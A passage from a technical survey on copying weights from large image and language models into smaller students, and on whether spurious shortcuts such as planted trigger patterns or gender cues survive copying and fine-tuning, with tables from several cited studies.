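| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| STL-10 | 61.5 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 92.3 |
| Flowers | 62.4 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| Pets | 25.0 | 68.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

Copying weights raised ViT-T's score on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, from 25.0 to 68.6, but this jump partly reflects a weakness of the ViT design. A ViT has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a convolutional network such as ConvNeXt has that assumption built in. On Pets, a ConvNeXt-F with random weights scored 72.9, higher than the ViT-T with copied weights. On ImageNet-1K, copying weights improved ConvNeXt-F by only 0.3 points, a difference that a change of random seed might also produce.

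The teachers had also been trained on far more data than the students. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, so a student with copied weights benefits indirectly from hundreds of times more pictures than one without them. The obvious alternative is to train the small network on some of that extra data directly. Xu and colleagues trained ViT-T on ImageNet-1K first and then on CIFAR-100, and it needed 60 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-1K to match the student with copied weights. They report that copying weights cut training time by a factor of 6.12. Counting the pictures processed gives about the same factor. The 60 epochs of ImageNet-1K come to about 77 million pictures, and the 300 epochs of CIFAR-100 that both students need come to 15 million, so the totals are about 92 million without copied weights and 15 million with them. This count leaves out the teacher's own training,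 which is reasonable only if somebody else has already done it.

In one experiment without the extra data, Xu and colleagues used a ViT-S trained only on ImageNet-1K both as the source of the copied weights and as the teacher for distillation on the same data set. The distilled student reached 74.8% from random weights and 76.0% from copied ones. Copying therefore helped a little even when the teacher had been trained on the same images as the student.

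These tests also had the four students needed to separate copying from distillation, although they measured accuracy and not shortcuts:

| Student (ViT-T) | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9 | 72.3 |
| Distillation only | 74.8 | 78.4 |
| Copied weights only | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Both | 76.0 | 83.9 |

On CIFAR-100, distillation alone added 6.1 points and copying weights alone added 9.1. Using both added 11.6, less than the 15.2-point sum of the separate gains, so the larger network's weights and outputs seem to supply some of the same knowledge.

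Medical imaging is a natural use for copied weights, because labelled scans are scarce. In *Dual-Model Weight Selection and Self-Knowledge Distillation for Medical Image Classification*, Tsutsumi, Li and colleagues (2025) filled two ViT-T students with different subsets of one teacher's weights, then trained the first to match both the labels and the second's outputs. Trained on 1% of a chest X-ray set, the first student scored 0.750, against 0.673 for the best of four comparison methods. With 10%, it scored 0.869, against 0.828. The method changes the training as well as the starting weights, so we can't tell from these scores how much the copying contributed.

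### What the copied weights contribute

A linear probe measures how useful a network's features are before the network is trained. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and trains only a simple classifier, a weighted sum, on its features. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, Xu and colleagues obtained 28.2% accuracy from a ViT-T with copied weights and 13.5% from one with random weights. For ConvNeXt-F the figures were 23.6% and 7.1%. The copied networks clearly had some usable features, but their accuracy was far below the 81.4% and 84.4% that the same networks reached after full training.

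Some of the benefit does not depend on the teacher's features staying connected. ViT-T still got more than half of its gain on CIFAR-100, reaching 77.4% accuracy, when the grids kept mismatched positions. Two other standard random initialisation methods, which choose the scale of the starting weights differently, gave 72.1% and 73.0%, so a better scale does not obviously explain the gain. Imitating the regular patterns in trained attention weights, without copying any weights, gave 74.7%.

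For ConvNeXt-F, however, the mismatched copy reached 82.8%, the same as a standard random method called Xavier initialisation, so there is no sign here that the mismatched weights carried anything learned. The properly matched copy beat the default random start by 3.0 points, but the best random start by only 1.6.

The size of the teacher matters too. ViT-T reached 81.4% with weights from ViT-S, 77.6% with weights from ViT-B and 76.9% with weights from ViT-L, although the larger teachers are better classifiers. This is probably because the cut removes more of a larger teacher's weights. A 192 × 192 grid is a quarter of a ViT-S grid, but only about 6% of a ViT-B grid and 3.5% of a ViT-L grid. With so little kept, the copy does no better than the mismatched copy from ViT-S. Four ways of choosing which of ViT-L's 24 layers to copy gave similar results, between 75.9% and 77.5%.

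The way the larger teacher had been trained also didn't matter much. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of ViT-B, each trained in a different way: from labels, from captions, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, or by matching different views of the same picture. The students scored between 75.7% and 77.6% on CIFAR-100. They differed more on STL-10, from 66.0% to 73.1%, so they may still have inherited some of what was specific to each teacher.

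Trained weights can also be a worse starting point than random ones. Xu and colleagues built a six-layer version of ViT-T, which reached 69.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when started from random weights and 77.6% when started from slices of ViT-S's first six layers. Starting instead from the first six layers of a trained ViT-T, copied at full width, gave 81.6%, but starting from its last six gave 62.0%, which is 7.6 points below the random start. Late layers have learned to work on the output of earlier ones, and here they received raw image patches instead.

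### Longer training narrows the gap

Starting from copied weights, ViT-T needed a third as many epochs to match the accuracy on CIFAR-100 that it reached from random weights. Samragh and colleagues found a similar reduction with weight subcloning, which keeps the most active positions. They halved the width of ViT-B, and the resulting student needed 10 epochs to reach 70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 40 epochs from random weights.

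Such figures measure how soon a network reaches a given level, and they are a poor guide to its final accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, Xu and colleagues doubled the training to 600 epochs and distorted the pictures less. The advantage of copied weights for ViT-T fell from 1.6 points to 1.1 (77.4% with copied weights, 76.3% with random ones). The longer run from random weights also beat the shorter run from copied ones, which reached 75.5%. For ConvNeXt-F, copied weights still led by 0.2 points after the longer training.

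The clearest record of a shrinking lead comes from language models. In *Small LLMs*, Xu and colleagues (a different team) trained a network with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its 32 layers, and trained what was left on new text from the same source. The control had the same 16-layer shape and the same new text, but random starting weights. These are the average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning:

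| Training after the start (billion tokens) | Random weights | Copied weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 10.9 |
| 30 | 55.5 | 62.6 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 60.7 | 64.4 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 0.8 |

The table also allows a comparison that includes the teacher's training. A student made by removing layers and copying the remaining weights scored 64.4 after 50 billion tokens of its own training, or 250 billion including the teacher's. A randomly initialised student trained on 250 billion tokens scored 66.0. Narrowing every layer instead gave a similar result, 66.3 against 67.5 for random initialisation. Two other ways of cutting the network still beat the longer random run, but by only 0.6 and 1.4 points, and each result comes from a single run. Pruning saves a lot of training when the teacher already exists, but may save none when the teacher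 is trained only to be pruned.

Copying weights helps less as more of the larger network is removed, but how quickly the advantage shrinks depends on what is removed. When Xu and colleagues kept only two of the 32 layers, removing 81% of the weights, the students that started from copied and random weights scored 48.1 and 48.3 after 50 billion tokens. When they removed the same share by narrowing all 32 layers, the students with copied weights still scored 5.1 points higher than those with random weights.

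### Why did weight selection fail for language models?

*Evaluating Weight Selection for Language Models*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested several ways of choosing which layers to copy and several ways of choosing positions within them. The resulting small networks consistently failed to beat randomly initialised ones and often did worse, both on text like their training data and on other text.

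This is hard to reconcile with the Llama results and two other successes. Samragh and colleagues cut GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers of width 1,280, down to the shape of GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers of width 1,024. They report that the smaller network reached a perplexity of 12 four times faster than one of the same shape started from random weights. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones.

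The other success is Inheritune, which copies early layers at full width. Sanyal and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Student | Random, 100,000 steps | Random, 200,000 steps | Inheritune |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 16 layers | 2.86 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, 18 layers | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| GPT-2 XLarge, 24 layers | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.64 |

For GPT-2 Large, the drop in loss from 2.97 to 2.80 lowers the perplexity from 19.5 to 16.4. The teacher had learned from the same text, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. But the GPT-2 Medium student was trained for three rounds of 100,000 steps, more than either of the two models it was compared with. And for GPT-2 XLarge, training from random weights for twice as long gave a better result than copying weights.

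Several differences in method could explain the conflict, but only an experiment that varied them one at a time could show which does.

The first possible explanation is width, since weight selection usually makes a network narrower and Inheritune does not. Sanyal and colleagues initialized a half-width GPT-2 Medium with weights from the full one, and its loss was 3.04, much worse than that of any 16-layer student. However, the half-width network is also much smaller than those students, and they did not train one from random weights for comparison, so the poor result may just reflect its size.

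Narrowing can't be the whole explanation, because subcloning and the Llama experiments also narrowed their students. Both ranked the positions by activity before choosing which to keep. Samragh and colleagues found that a few positions in the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. Evenly spaced selection keeps or drops these by chance, and dropping them could upset the normalisation steps, which divide each value by the typical size (the root mean square) of all the values in the stream. Suppose a stream holds 1, −1, 1 and 29. Its typical size is about 14.5, so the first value becomes 0.07. If the student keeps only the first and third positions, the typical size is 1 and the first value stays at 1. The next layer then receives an input about 14.5 times larger than the one its weights were trained on. This mechanism is plausible but incomplete, because Samragh and colleagues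 saw the same large values in image classifiers, where weight selection works.

Training settings may also matter. Samragh and colleagues tuned them separately for each kind of start. For their image classifier, the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.002 from random weights and 0.0001 from copied ones. The larger steps that suit a random start may overwrite what the copied weights contain. The Llama experiments also used a learning rate chosen for each run. Samragh and colleagues also found that training went faster when they rescaled the copied weights to make up for the missing inputs, and when the teacher was closer in size to the student. GPT-2 Large was a better source for GPT-2 Medium than the more accurate GPT-2 XL.

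Finally, language models have plenty of data. Weight selection added little even to image classifiers once they had a million pictures, so a gain of about zero on billions of tokens would fit the trend. Plentiful data would not explain students that did *worse* than those started from random weights. Another experiment by Sanyal and colleagues is more relevant to that result. They copied only the late layers of a trained GPT-2 Medium into a second network of the same size and gave the earlier layers random weights. The second network did worse than one with random weights throughout, much as the last six layers of ViT-T did on their own.

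The failure probably comes from the weight selection method rather than from language models in general. After 50 billion tokens, the narrowed Llama students scored 66.3 with copied weights and 59.9 with random ones. Copying weights can therefore help a narrower language model if the copied positions are well chosen and the training settings suit the copy.

### Would a shortcut survive the cut?

None of these experiments measured shortcuts, so the following is an inference. If a copy preserves few of the teacher's useful features, it probably preserves few of its shortcuts too, because evenly spaced selection does not distinguish useful features from shortcuts. A ViT-T filled from ViT-L should then inherit fewer shortcuts than one filled from ViT-S, and a student made of whole layers should inherit the most. If so, the methods that give the best small networks also carry the greatest risk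 of passing on shortcuts.

One reason to be careful with this argument is that a copy can look useless at first and still contain a good deal. Immediately after Xu and colleagues narrowed their Llama-type teacher, its perplexity on one set of texts was about 36,800 and its average test score was 33.5, roughly what guessing would give. The same student later scored 66.3. A shortcut could also be present in a freshly copied network without showing up in a test.

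A shortcut may also be simpler than the core feature. Telling water from land may take little more than colour and texture, while telling a gull from a woodpecker takes shape and detail. Cutting the teacher down to a smaller network could therefore destroy most of the features that distinguish birds but leave those that detect water largely intact. To test this, one could fit two linear probes to the copied network before any training, one for the bird and one for the background, and compare both with the same probes on random weights.

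## Does further training erase what came with the weights?

Further training often leaves a copied shortcut in place. How much of it survives depends mainly on how far training moves the weights, and on whether the new data contradict the shortcut or never contain its cue. Nearly all the evidence comes from students as large as their teachers.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of task

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues pasted a trigger pattern, a yellow square, onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures without changing the labels, so that the square became a sign of a dog. They trained one ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on the altered ImageNet and another on the clean version. They then fine-tuned both on other data sets that never contained the square.

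Salman and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of correctly classified pictures that a network gets wrong when the square is pasted in. The difference in sensitivity between students of the biased teacher and students of the clean one was larger when they froze the copied weights and trained only a new last layer than when they trained all the weights. Marking a small fraction of the source pictures was enough to produce a difference. Marking more made the teacher more sensitive but had no clear effect on how much sensitivity remained after fine-tuning. When all the weights were trained, several other network designs kept less of the sensitivity than ResNet-18 did.

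The new data in these tests contained no information about the square. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried data that contradicted the shortcut, by adding the square equally often to pictures of every class. Training only the last layer on this data left the network somewhat sensitive to the square, but training all the weights removed that sensitivity.

A more natural shortcut proved harder to remove. The task was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the spurious feature was gender:

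| Training faces | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased teacher | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unbiased teacher | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| New data, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New data, one-fifth men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| New data, half men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The rule that men are old and women are young is right for 80% of the faces the biased teacher was trained on, but for only 50% of the faces in each of the three new sets. Networks started from the biased teacher's weights still stayed more sensitive to gender than networks started from the unbiased teacher's. This held for all three new sets, including when all the weights were trained.

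One possible reason that balanced data removed the reliance on the square but not on gender is that the square is a separate pattern a network can learn to ignore, whereas the visual signs of gender and age overlap in a face. Another is that a network may fit all 10,000 new faces while still using gender a little, and once it makes no errors on them, further training barely changes it.

Two further tests used cues that the new data did not contain. In one, the teacher learned to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which people appeared with every dog and no cat. After fine-tuning on 485 dogs and 485 cats without people, the network was still highly sensitive to people. The other test used associations that an ordinary ImageNet network had learned without anyone planting or amplifying them: round yellow shapes with tennis balls, and a wire pattern with chain-link fences. Salman and colleagues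 overlaid these patterns on pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither object. The patterns pushed the fine-tuned networks towards particular classes, but did not do this to networks trained from random weights. The response to the patterns had therefore come with the weights, although this doesn't mean that the fine-tuned networks used it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

### How much can new data correct?

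Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned image models can inherit biases, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with a negligible effect on performance. That fits the yellow-square shortcut, which disappeared once the data contradicted it and all the weights could change. The CelebA result is harder to reconcile with their finding, and suggests that balancing a data set is not always enough.

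The amount of new data also matters. According to *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), models kept more of their original gender biases after fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, than on the much larger Open Images. But the larger data set could also introduce new biases, so a network that has lost the shortcuts it inherited may have learned others from its new data.

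For language models, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) offers indirect evidence. Its method changes a base model's weights to reduce social biases. The same changes also strongly reduced biases when added to versions of Llama and Mistral that had already been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. This suggests that instruction tuning had left the relevant weights largely unchanged, which is unsurprising if the tuning data did little to contradict the biases. The paper goes further and claims that biases become fixed in pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify them, but the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is unable to do so.

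### Straight paths between networks

A geometric picture helps to explain why fine-tuning can leave a cue in use. Think of all the weights of a network as one point, θ, in a space with a dimension for every weight, and of the loss as the height of the ground at that point. Training walks downhill. The straight path between two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂ is

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₁ + t · θ₂

with t running from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. If the losses at the two ends are 0.1 and 0.3, the loss halfway should be no more than 0.2, and the same rule applies at every other point. Two networks that pass this test are linearly connected. If the loss rises above the line, there is a barrier between them.

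Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether networks that use different cues are linearly connected. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box added at a location that depended on the label, and another on pictures without the box. To test which cue a network used, they moved the box to a random place, removed it, or kept it and replaced the picture underneath with one from another class.

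The two networks relied on different cues, and every straight path between them crossed a barrier of high loss. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, which does not change what it computes, did not remove the barrier, but curved paths with low loss were easy to find. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two trained networks, even after reordering, the networks must rely on different cues. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

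They then took networks trained on pictures with boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on pictures without any. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated it from the original, and it no longer used the box. Relying on boxes doesn't raise the loss on pictures without them, so small steps can reach nearby weights with low loss without removing that reliance.

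The one exception was a network whose original training pictures all had a box. It had learned nothing else of use, and it learned new cues in further training even at a small learning rate. A network that has also learned the core feature can do well on the clean pictures while keeping the shortcut.

The conjecture does not imply that two linearly connected networks use the same cues, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. In a linear model with outputs y = Wx, for instance, two different grids of weights W₁ and W₂ can both give the right answers on the training data by using different inputs. Their average gives the right answers too, so there is no barrier. The straight path therefore does not prove that a fine-tuned network still uses the box. The evidence for that comes from the tests with moved boxes and swapped pictures.

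### Training a network across a barrier

If a barrier tends to separate networks with different cues, one way to get rid of a cue is to build a barrier deliberately. Lubana and colleagues call this connectivity-based fine-tuning. It needs some pictures that contain the cue and a small set without it, and its loss has three parts:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

L_clean is the usual label loss on the clean pictures, and K is the number of classes. The barrier term is

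L_barrier = average over t of | 1 − L_cue(θ(t)) |

where L_cue(θ(t)) is the label loss on pictures with the cue, at a point on the straight path from the current weights to the original ones. The points come mostly from the middle of the path. This term is smallest when the loss there is 1, so reducing it creates a barrier, and the fixed target prevents the loss from growing without limit. L_invariance compares the network's average internal activations for clean pictures and cue pictures of the same class, and adds up the squared distances. It trains the network to treat the two kinds of picture alike.

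Lubana and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks. In the CIFAR-10 version, the box appeared in 60% of the original training pictures, and 2,500 clean pictures were available for fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Training on the clean pictures | No box | Box in usual place | Box moved at random | Picture swapped, box kept |
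|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Random initialisation | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 75.7% accuracy on clean pictures, so a test without boxes would have missed the shortcut. Accuracy dropped to 23.6% when the box was in a random place. Random initialisation avoided the shortcut but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 28 points. Connectivity-based fine-tuning kept most of the benefit of the copied weights and almost eliminated reliance on the box.

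Ordinary fine-tuning worked better when the box had been more common. With boxes on 90% of the original pictures, accuracy with moved boxes was 49.6% after fine-tuning at the medium learning rate, about twice the figure in the table. This fits the exception above, since a network that relies on the box for almost everything has more to relearn from clean pictures. At a small learning rate, however, accuracy was 15.3%.

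Removing the barrier term and removing the invariance term caused different failures. On CIFAR-100 with 60% boxes, Lubana and colleagues found that removing the barrier term raised the share of swapped pictures that the network labelled by the cue from 14.6% to 81.6%. In another data set, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. Without the invariance term, accuracy there was 74.2% with no cue but only 40.4% with the usual cue, because the network had learned to use the cue in reverse.

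The method is less successful on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100 with 90% boxes, the full version still labelled 46.0% of swapped pictures by the cue. All these cues are also artificial and easy to add or remove. It would be much harder to collect matching sets of pictures with and without the signs of gender in a face.

### The cost of a warm start

Copied weights can also lower accuracy when no shortcut is involved. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a data set and then, from the resulting weights, on all of it. They compared these warm starts with random initialisation followed by training on all the data. For a ResNet-18 trained with the optimiser Adam, the accuracies in percent were:

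| Data set | Random initialisation | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Both kinds of network fitted their training data about equally well, so the warm-started ones had learned something that worked less well on new pictures. A change of task can't be the cause, because the first half of the data came from the same source as the rest. Training on the first half for only a few epochs was enough to worsen performance on new pictures. Logistic regression, a linear model, was hardly affected.

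Ash and Adams also varied the learning rate and the number of pictures per training step. Some warm-started networks then matched randomly initialised ones, but they did so by overwriting their starting weights. Their final weights had little correlation with the starting ones, and they took about as long to train as randomly initialised networks. Standard penalties on large weights narrowed the gap but did not close it.

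The remedy that worked, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight once before the new round of training:

θ_new = λ · θ_old + p, with p drawn from N(0, σ²)

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. Setting λ to 1 without noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting it to 0 gives a random initialization. In one experiment, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and trained to convergence after each batch. With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, it was as accurate as a network restarted from random weights each time, and it trained much faster.

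Ash and Adams suggest that the method works by balancing the corrections from old and new data. A warm-started network already fits the old pictures, so the new ones produce much larger corrections. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about all the pictures, old and new. In a simple network with L layers, no bias terms and ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, multiplying the weights by λ multiplies every output score by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, scores of 8, 2 and 0 become 1.73, 0.43 and 0, and the highest probability falls from 0.997 to 0.69.

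Shrinking the weights does not change the order of the scores, so if a network of this kind classifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, it will still do so afterwards. Shrinking alone removes no shortcut, though it may make one easier to unlearn. Ash and Adams did not measure shortcuts. The noise can damage what a network has learned, and adding noise before distillation is a related way to remove unwanted behaviour.

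### Does the loss from a warm start still appear?

Later experiments on image classifiers confirm it. Ash and Adams had not used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that a gap remained even with augmentation, though combining it with shrink-and-perturb and a penalty on large weights narrowed the gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test, training on half the data and then all of it, and found that the best standard remedy depended on the network. In small models, penalties on the weights generally beat random initialisation, while shrink-and-perturb helped only slightly. In VGG-16, a larger model, shrink-and-perturb did well and the penalties gave no advantage over random initialisation.

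The most useful explanation comes from Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. Weights tend to grow during training, so a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. For optimisers such as Adam, the effective learning rate is roughly

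effective learning rate = learning rate / ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate halves. Learning rates also usually fall during training, so by the time the new data arrive, the network may hardly be able to change its features. Lyle and colleagues held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the new data. The final accuracy was then the same whichever share of the data the network had started with.

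This agrees with the box experiments, in which a large learning rate also erased what the network had learned before. In both cases, the size of the steps relative to the weights seems to determine whether old features survive. But when Lubana and colleagues used a large learning rate with only 2,500 clean pictures, the networks stopped relying on the box but were often rather inaccurate, because the steps had overwritten useful features too.

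Evidence for language models is more recent and comes from starting large networks from small ones. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) placed a small model's weights inside a larger grid, filled the rest with zeros, shrank the copied weights to 40% of their size and added noise everywhere. Every kind of copy they compared learned faster than random initialisation at first, but only the version with zeros, shrinking and noise still matched or beat random initialisation as training continued. Doubling the number of weights gave the most reliable gains, which were greatest below 20 training tokens per weight and shrank with longer training. When the model was enlarged beyond a certain factor, random initialisation was just as fast.

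Ash and Adams found that starting from weights trained on a different data set often helped when the new data were scarce, but that random initialisation often overtook this warm start as the data increased. It was hard to predict how much data this would take, and when the data sets were dissimilar, random initialisation was sometimes better however much data there was. Shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as the better of these two starting points.

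### A case of less bias after fine-tuning

Copied weights don't always increase reliance on a cue. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) measured how much image classifiers use where things are in a picture. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and adds a list of numbers to each patch to mark its place. Their score estimates what share of a prediction depends on these position markers rather than on the patches' content.

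Bruintjes and van Gemert took a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with a position score of about 0.2, and fine-tuned it on several data sets. The fine-tuned networks had slightly lower position scores than networks of the same design trained from random weights. They speculate that a network may have difficulty adapting its use of position to the new data and so end up using it less.

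The difference is small and comes from only one training run per network, so it could be due to chance. Position is also not always a shortcut. In SVHN, the task is to read the middle digit of a house number, so a network needs position to pick out that digit. But if the difference is real, copied weights can make a student rely less on a cue than it otherwise would.

### What carries over to a smaller student?

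No published study appears to have planted a shortcut in a large network, initialized a smaller one with some of its weights, and measured how much the small one relies on the shortcut. In the closest experiment, Cheng and colleagues distilled from teachers trained to avoid shortcuts and, if the student was smaller, also copied the teacher's first few layers into it. On average, this brought the student's spurious gap 1.2 points closer to the teacher's than distillation alone did. Measured relative to students without a teacher, the improvement over distillation alone was only 0.2 points. They consider the gains non-significant. The averages also include students as large as their teachers, and the experiment tested whether resistance to a shortcut carries over, not whether the shortcut itself does.

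Part of the argument for survival applies to a student made by weight selection. ViT-S and ViT-T both split pictures into patches, and if the patches are the same size, every first-layer neuron that the student keeps still has all its pixel weights. So, as in the linear models described earlier, plain gradient descent can't change the neuron's response to a pattern if the new pictures contain no trace of it. The guarantee is weaker in practice because many training runs shrink all the weights slightly at every step, and Adam rescales each weight's correction separately. Even if the response survives, later layers have lost many of their inputs and may no longer pass it on to the output.

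The geometric picture applies less well to a student cut from a larger network, because it assumes a trained network with a low loss. Just after cutting, a student such as the narrowed Llama model usually has a high loss. It has to change a great deal to become useful, and those changes may remove a shortcut. But copied weights often need small training steps, as they did in weight subcloning, and small steps make a shortcut more likely to survive. Which effect is stronger is a matter of conjecture.

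The drop in accuracy from a warm start may not carry over to weight selection either. Weight selection did not lower accuracy even on ImageNet-1K, where training data were plentiful. Perhaps keeping only some of the teacher's weights disrupts its solution enough to have an effect like shrink-and-perturb, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A shortcut may also occupy its own part of the network. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on a task whose core feature was whether two binary inputs differed. A third input, the shortcut, usually predicted the answer. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and that an extremely strong correlation between the shortcut and the answer prevents it from learning the core feature in the same training time. Preliminary evidence suggests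 that when the correlation is weaker, the network eventually learns the core feature too, but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

If large networks are organised in a similar way, whether a shortcut survives could depend on which neurons the student receives. If five neurons in a wide layer each carry the shortcut and the student keeps a random half of the layer, it would receive at least one of the five, and so at least part of the shortcut, about 97% of the time (1 − (½)⁵).

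The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train one ViT-S on pictures with the yellow square and another on clean pictures, initialize a ViT-T from each one's weights, and train both ViT-Ts on the same new data. Testing the ViT-Ts with the square before, during and after this training would show whether the shortcut carried over to the smaller model and how quickly further training removed it.

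## Which layers hold a shortcut, and does it matter which are copied?

A shortcut is spread over more than one layer. In image classifiers, earlier layers mostly make the cue available, and the last layer causes most of the harm by giving it too much weight. A student that receives only a teacher's first layers probably gets the cue without that weighting, and how much it relies on the cue then depends on its own training data. This is an inference, because the experiments that locate shortcuts do not copy layers into smaller networks.

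### Training parts of a network on different data

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) train different parts of a network on different data to find out what each part contributes. They use two versions of a data set: a clean one, where the cue is unrelated to the label, and a biased one, where it nearly always matches the label. They divide the network into six blocks and train two networks with this structure side by side. They train the first only on clean pictures. After every training step, they copy some of its blocks, say the first three, into the second network and train the second network's other blocks on the biased versions of the same pictures. The second network ends up with early blocks trained on clean data and late blocks trained on biased data, which have adapted to each other throughout training. Swapping the two data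 sets gives a network with biased early blocks and clean late ones.

They call this counterfactual training, because it shows what would have happened if only some of the blocks had met the shortcut. It gives two measures, both based on the error rate on clean test pictures:

encoding by the early blocks = error(all blocks biased) − error(early clean, late biased)

forgetting by the early blocks = error(early biased, late clean) − error(all blocks clean)

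Encoding is the part of the damage that disappears when the early blocks are clean but the later ones still learn from biased pictures. High encoding means that the early blocks make the spurious feature easy to use. Forgetting is the part that remains when the early blocks are biased but the later ones learn from clean pictures. High forgetting means that the early blocks have lost core features that the later ones can't recover.

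One of the networks is DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer with the same depth and width as ViT-T. Tsoy and Konstantinov started it from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 pictures with a handwritten digit in the top left corner. In the biased version, the digit gave away the class in 127 of every 128 pictures. This raised the error on clean test pictures from 3.4% to 17.5%, an increase of 14.1 points. The table shows how much each block adds to the two measures when it joins the blocks before it, as a share of that increase:

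| Block | Contents | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patch input | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | Layers 1–3 | 40.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | Layers 4–6 | 39.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | Layers 7–9 | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| 4 | Layers 10–12 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| 5 | Last layer (classifier) | 0.1% | 80.6% |

About 80% of the encoding happens in the first six transformer layers, and about 80% of the forgetting happens in the last layer. "Forgetting" is a loose term here, since the last layer only weighs the features it receives. The second figure means that when all twelve transformer layers came from the biased network and only the last layer learned from clean pictures, about 80% of the damage disappeared.

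Testing blocks one at a time gives different results. A single clean block in an otherwise biased DeiT-Ti removed at most 49% of the damage, and the six separate contributions add up to about 151%, so they overlap. A single biased block among clean ones caused at most 1% of the damage, evidently because the other blocks can compensate for it.

Mixing clean and biased blocks can also produce a higher error than using only biased ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained VGG-11, an older convolutional network, to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. Its error was 21.3% when every block was biased, but 32.5% when the fifth of its six blocks was clean. They suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the gender cue, so the biased blocks around it mixed the cue with core features and degraded both.

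### Different cues enter at different depths

The digit is a simple cue, and more complex ones enter later. The next table again uses DeiT-Ti and gives error rates on clean test pictures. "First half" means the patch input and the first six layers. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Spurious feature | All clean | All biased | First half clean, rest biased | First half biased, rest clean |
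|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner (CIFAR-10) | 3.4% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Background (Waterbirds) | 2.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| Gender (CelebA) | 5.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 6.2% |

A clean first half removes most of the damage from the digit, about half of the damage from backgrounds and little of the damage from gender. This makes sense if the network combines the visual signs of gender only in later layers. A biased first half does little harm in any of the three cases, as long as the rest of the network learns from clean pictures.

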